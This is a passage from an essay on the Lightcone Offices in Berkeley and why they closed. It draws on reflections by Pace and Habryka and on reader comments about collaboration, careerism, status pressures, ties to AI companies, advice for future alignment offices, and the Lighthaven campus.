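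Pace himself was much less positive about collaboration. He thought few new projects had come from people working together in the space, except where they already had a long history with each other. He gave no count and wrote the message quickly. He had also just discovered that he had been missing some of the office's benefits, so he may have missed some projects too. But a manager can notice a new project more easily than good advice given over lunch. Even if the office produced few new partnerships, it could have helped many people with work they were already doing.

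He was also disappointed that members did not invest in each other. He had hoped they would believe that the people around them could become world-class and change the course of history, and would help each other get there. He looked for signs of this in art people made about the place, such as songs, stories and in-jokes, and soon after the opening he concluded that they would not commit themselves so fully. Few workplaces would pass this test, but Lightcone had wanted more than a pleasant workplace. He partly blamed the office format, which leaves out much of people's lives, including most of their socializing, but was otherwise unsure why it had happened.

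Pace named three exceptions: Mennen's math talks, Wentworth's framing practica and some of the ways the shard theory teams worked together. Mennen and Wentworth had put effort into something other members could use, and the shard theorists seemed to him to be working together in the hope of doing something incredible. These examples show that the office could support the kind of cooperation he wanted. As with Larsen's testimony, though, it is hard to separate the office's effect from that of SERI MATS, because two of the three examples, Wentworth and Team Shard, were also part of that program.

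### Long stays and short workshops

Pace nevertheless used SERI MATS as his main example of how the office had gone wrong. He thought Lightcone had invested far too much in the participants relative to the effort it had put into getting to know them and teaching them its ways of thinking. He would have chosen a smaller group through a four-day workshop modeled on AIRCS, a series that introduced computer scientists to AI risk.

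Running an office also gave him little room to experiment. He might have wanted to help members start projects, teach them useful concepts or raise the standard of argument, but offering desks mostly meant promising to provide a basic resource and not interfere. He imagined replacing the office with a kind of continuous festival, with workshops, retreats and events for different audiences, which might include a small office for independent alignment researchers.

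Larsen's experience is a reason for caution about this plan. He valued having many researchers and learners to talk to, and stricter selection would have left each scholar with fewer. SERI MATS had also already screened applicants through mentors' questions and a trial project. A workshop would have let Lightcone meet them in person before committing to a whole summer, but four days is a short time to judge a beginner. The people who looked best might just have been those who already knew the field.

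### Careerism

Pace thought that the EA and longtermist community had become more professionalized and more focused on networking over the previous two years, and that many more careerists were working at the office and attending events. He believed some newcomers were looking for an interesting, well-paid job among pleasant people, or had noticed how much money the community was handing out on trust.

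One of his interviewees often could not tell whether newcomers were interested in some research or were trying to learn how the community rewarded people, because they asked similar questions in both cases. That makes networking less useful, since researchers don't know whom to make time for. It also makes careerism hard to measure, because some of the people suspected of it were probably just curious.

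Pace had also seen people in alignment gain reputations too quickly. Anyone who showed intelligent thought or won some respect could soon be considered a "great researcher" whom newcomers were supposed to learn from. He thought fewer than a dozen people had done really great work, and that most people should think about the problem fairly independently.

In his October 2022 message, Habryka wrote that a substantial fraction of alignment researchers were mainly trying to make the field look legitimate, rather than to solve its problems. A commenter on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, probably Larsen (another reader called him Thomas), put the share at 10 to 20 percent. He thought that Team Shard, most independent researchers he could think of and the SERI MATS people he knew were all trying to make progress. Habryka replied that about 70 percent of the field's money and full-time staff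 went toward seeking legitimacy instead.

A third commenter suggested that the two were partly counting different people. Thomas may have had in mind those who had actually contributed alignment research, while Habryka included many others who had received grants for it or worked on building more capable models at Anthropic. The commenter guessed that this explained 10 to 30 percent of the difference, so most of it was a real disagreement. Habryka had read many grant applications through his work for the Long-Term Future Fund, so he had seen more of the field. But Thomas was describing the sort of people who worked at Lightcone, and his estimate may be the better guide to the researchers there, though it is less useful for the community builders.

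### Status, and thinking away from Berkeley

Habryka thought that the arrival of Lightcone and Constellation, together with more money and status, had made the community's inner circles a lot worse. He ran one of the two offices and was generally well informed, but he still worried about being left out of some important event or group. He feared that by founding the office he had helped create a hierarchy that had little to do with what he cared about.

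Many people in alignment had told him that they found it hard to think clearly in this environment, and many said their thinking had improved after they left Berkeley or distanced themselves somewhat from the core of the community. Several people he had considered promising a few years earlier now actively wanted to stay away. A reader asked what caused this, and someone, apparently Habryka, answered that it was a status hierarchy with high stakes and unclear rules. He felt strong pressure to hold certain views and to display "good judgement". The pressure had grown after FTX collapsed, because funding was scarcer and seeming unreasonable had worse consequences.

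These reports seem to conflict with Larsen's, but the two may come from people at different stages. Beginners mostly need to learn what others already know, which is easier around other people. More experienced researchers need to depart from what others think, and may find this easier when they work away from them. The complaint was also about Berkeley as a whole, so people who felt this way might not have felt better there without the office.

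Habryka qualified his account. He didn't know whether there was evidence that people became more productive after leaving. He suspected that some of his unhappiness was ordinary alienation as his social world became more professional, and he observed that people in that position tend to invent elaborate reasons for preferring the old ways. He also felt somewhat threatened by the growing expectation that alignment researchers have advanced machine learning skills. In his statement for the closing announcement, he said he respected many people at the office and was glad about Lightcone's overall effect on the community.

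More broadly, he worried that the EA and alignment communities might be doing more harm than good, especially by speeding up AI development. If so, an office that made them more effective would add to the harm. Pace was less pessimistic about the office itself. For most of the time it was open, he had thought the people there were worth supporting, and he wanted to move on mainly because he thought Lightcone could do something greater.

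### Connections to the AI companies

Habryka appears to have written, in a reply, that causing people to work at OpenAI and Anthropic, and supporting those companies in other ways, had been a "huge component" of the offices. He regarded both companies as central players in an extremely harmful AI arms race.

The reader who was building the field in France was surprised to learn this. The reader said that people in France who learned about AI risk wanted to slow the companies down or work on alignment, not speed the companies up, and asked how Lightcone had ended up doing this and why it didn't stop. Pace compared the office to one department of a large company. The department may work well and make good choices, but its staff still share responsibility if the chief executive is stealing or the product is unethical. He had never worked for FTX or OpenAI, but he had supported a community that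 supported them, and he expected such organizations to keep capturing some of the resources he provided.

Pace also described how an office like his could help another Bankman-Fried. A clever and charismatic person with terrible ethics could get in on a good reputation, persuade other capable members to join a project that promised to do good, and then use their work for something corrupt. One reader thought Bankman-Fried owed his standing to his money, so someone without money or power would struggle to gain the same trust. Pace disagreed, saying Bankman-Fried had won over respected people in other ways too.

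Habryka did not say how many people took jobs at the companies, and some of them would have gone there anyway. Still, his claim is compatible with Pace's remark that there were few new projects. The office may have helped people join existing organizations more than it helped them start new ones. Someone who found a job that way would probably consider it a benefit, but Habryka saw it as a harm because of his opinion of the employers.

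### Advice for the next office

A user who had worked at the offices since shortly after they opened gave more practical advice in a comment, repeating what they had told someone who might set up another alignment office. The commenter was probably Wentworth, who was a regular there and whose research interests fit the advice.

The commenter recommended choosing people who want to understand agents (systems that pursue goals) over people who mainly want to reduce AI risk. In the commenter's experience, people who approached alignment work with curiosity tended to have this interest, while those without it tended to focus on avoiding doom. The commenter also wanted people who were improving themselves a lot or helping others do so, and gave Alex Turner and Nate Soares as examples.

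At least 60 to 70 percent of the office should score highly on each trait. These need not be the same people, so the targets could be met with only 20 to 40 percent scoring highly on both. The author wanted to influence what people talked about by default, which depends on the majority.

The traits also had to be different from general competence or status. The author argued that an office's criteria should exclude some competent or prominent people, because otherwise people there will end up competing for status. Lightcone had done nearly the opposite by basing most of its invitations on good standing in the community.

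The author thought that meta work, such as field-building, strategy and forecasting, should be rare, and that conversations at Lightcone turned to it far too often. The author considered this one of the main ways the office had gone wrong. Almost anyone can join a conversation about strategy, but few can follow one about a technical problem, so a few people doing meta work can change what the whole room talks about. AI Impacts was too small to account for most of this talk, so most of it must have come from other people, perhaps including technical researchers on their lunch breaks.

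Finally, the author suggested charging for desks, even if grants covered most of the price. When something is free, there are always people waiting for it, and someone has to keep refusing them. The author thought this gatekeeping had produced the unpleasant status dynamics that burned out the Lightcone team. An office could instead charge members for guests beyond a minimum allowance, so it would turn down and upset fewer people.

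Charging dues, as FAR Labs did, would not entirely remove status from the process, because many independent researchers live on grants and their ability to pay depends on what funders think of them. But low dues would still discourage people who only wanted free space, without requiring the office manager to judge each of them.

One reader strongly disagreed with selecting people for an interest in agents, and thought it would be quite bad to lock in a particular approach to AI safety research. Another had read the advice as applying to one office, perhaps a smaller one, and saw no harm in a single hub for people who think about alignment in terms of agency. A single hub works if people with other approaches have somewhere else to go. In Berkeley in 2022, the only other main office was Constellation, which was harder to get into, so a newcomer with an unfashionable approach might have had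 no office.

Another commenter defended the strategists. This person mostly accepted the idea of a single-agenda office and thought 10 to 20 percent was a reasonable share for strategy and other meta work, but considered the people doing it crucial. Without anyone to work out how the technical research would reduce risk, the commenter argued, researchers might overlook better approaches or never realize that their work was useless. The commenter thought the field had too little of both strategy and technical work, and would have welcomed some offices where 70 percent of the people did strategy, so did not think it was bad that Lightcone had a lot of it.

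These two commenters could both be right about the same lunch conversations. Talking about strategy can be valuable when people who work on strategy do it carefully, and distracting when everyone else defaults to it because it is easy. Nobody described the conversations in enough detail to show which was more common at Lightcone.

### What Lighthaven does differently

In early 2025, a reader of *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* asked why Lightcone was prioritizing Lighthaven after deciding that its offices might have been harmful. To this reader, the campus looked like a more expensive version of the same thing. Another reader thought the two places had overlapping but distinct audiences, and that the offices had been more closely tied to EA in a way that seemed bad. The offices were also basically for coworking, while Lighthaven was more of a conference venue with a few desks.

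Pace said the team had come to regret investing in a particular community, but had never concluded that physical spaces were unimportant. He said Lighthaven had turned out pretty close to his 2023 idea of a continuous festival, and that this made him value the space quite differently.

Habryka now wanted to charge whenever possible, even if that meant losing some arrangements that would have benefited everyone. Lighthaven also chooses its permanent residents far more carefully than the offices chose their members. But he considered Lighthaven much less insular, because its large events bring in people from neighboring communities and help ideas move between them. He felt good about supporting everyone in the small resident group, but would have felt at least very conflicted about offering the same services to everyone who had used the offices.
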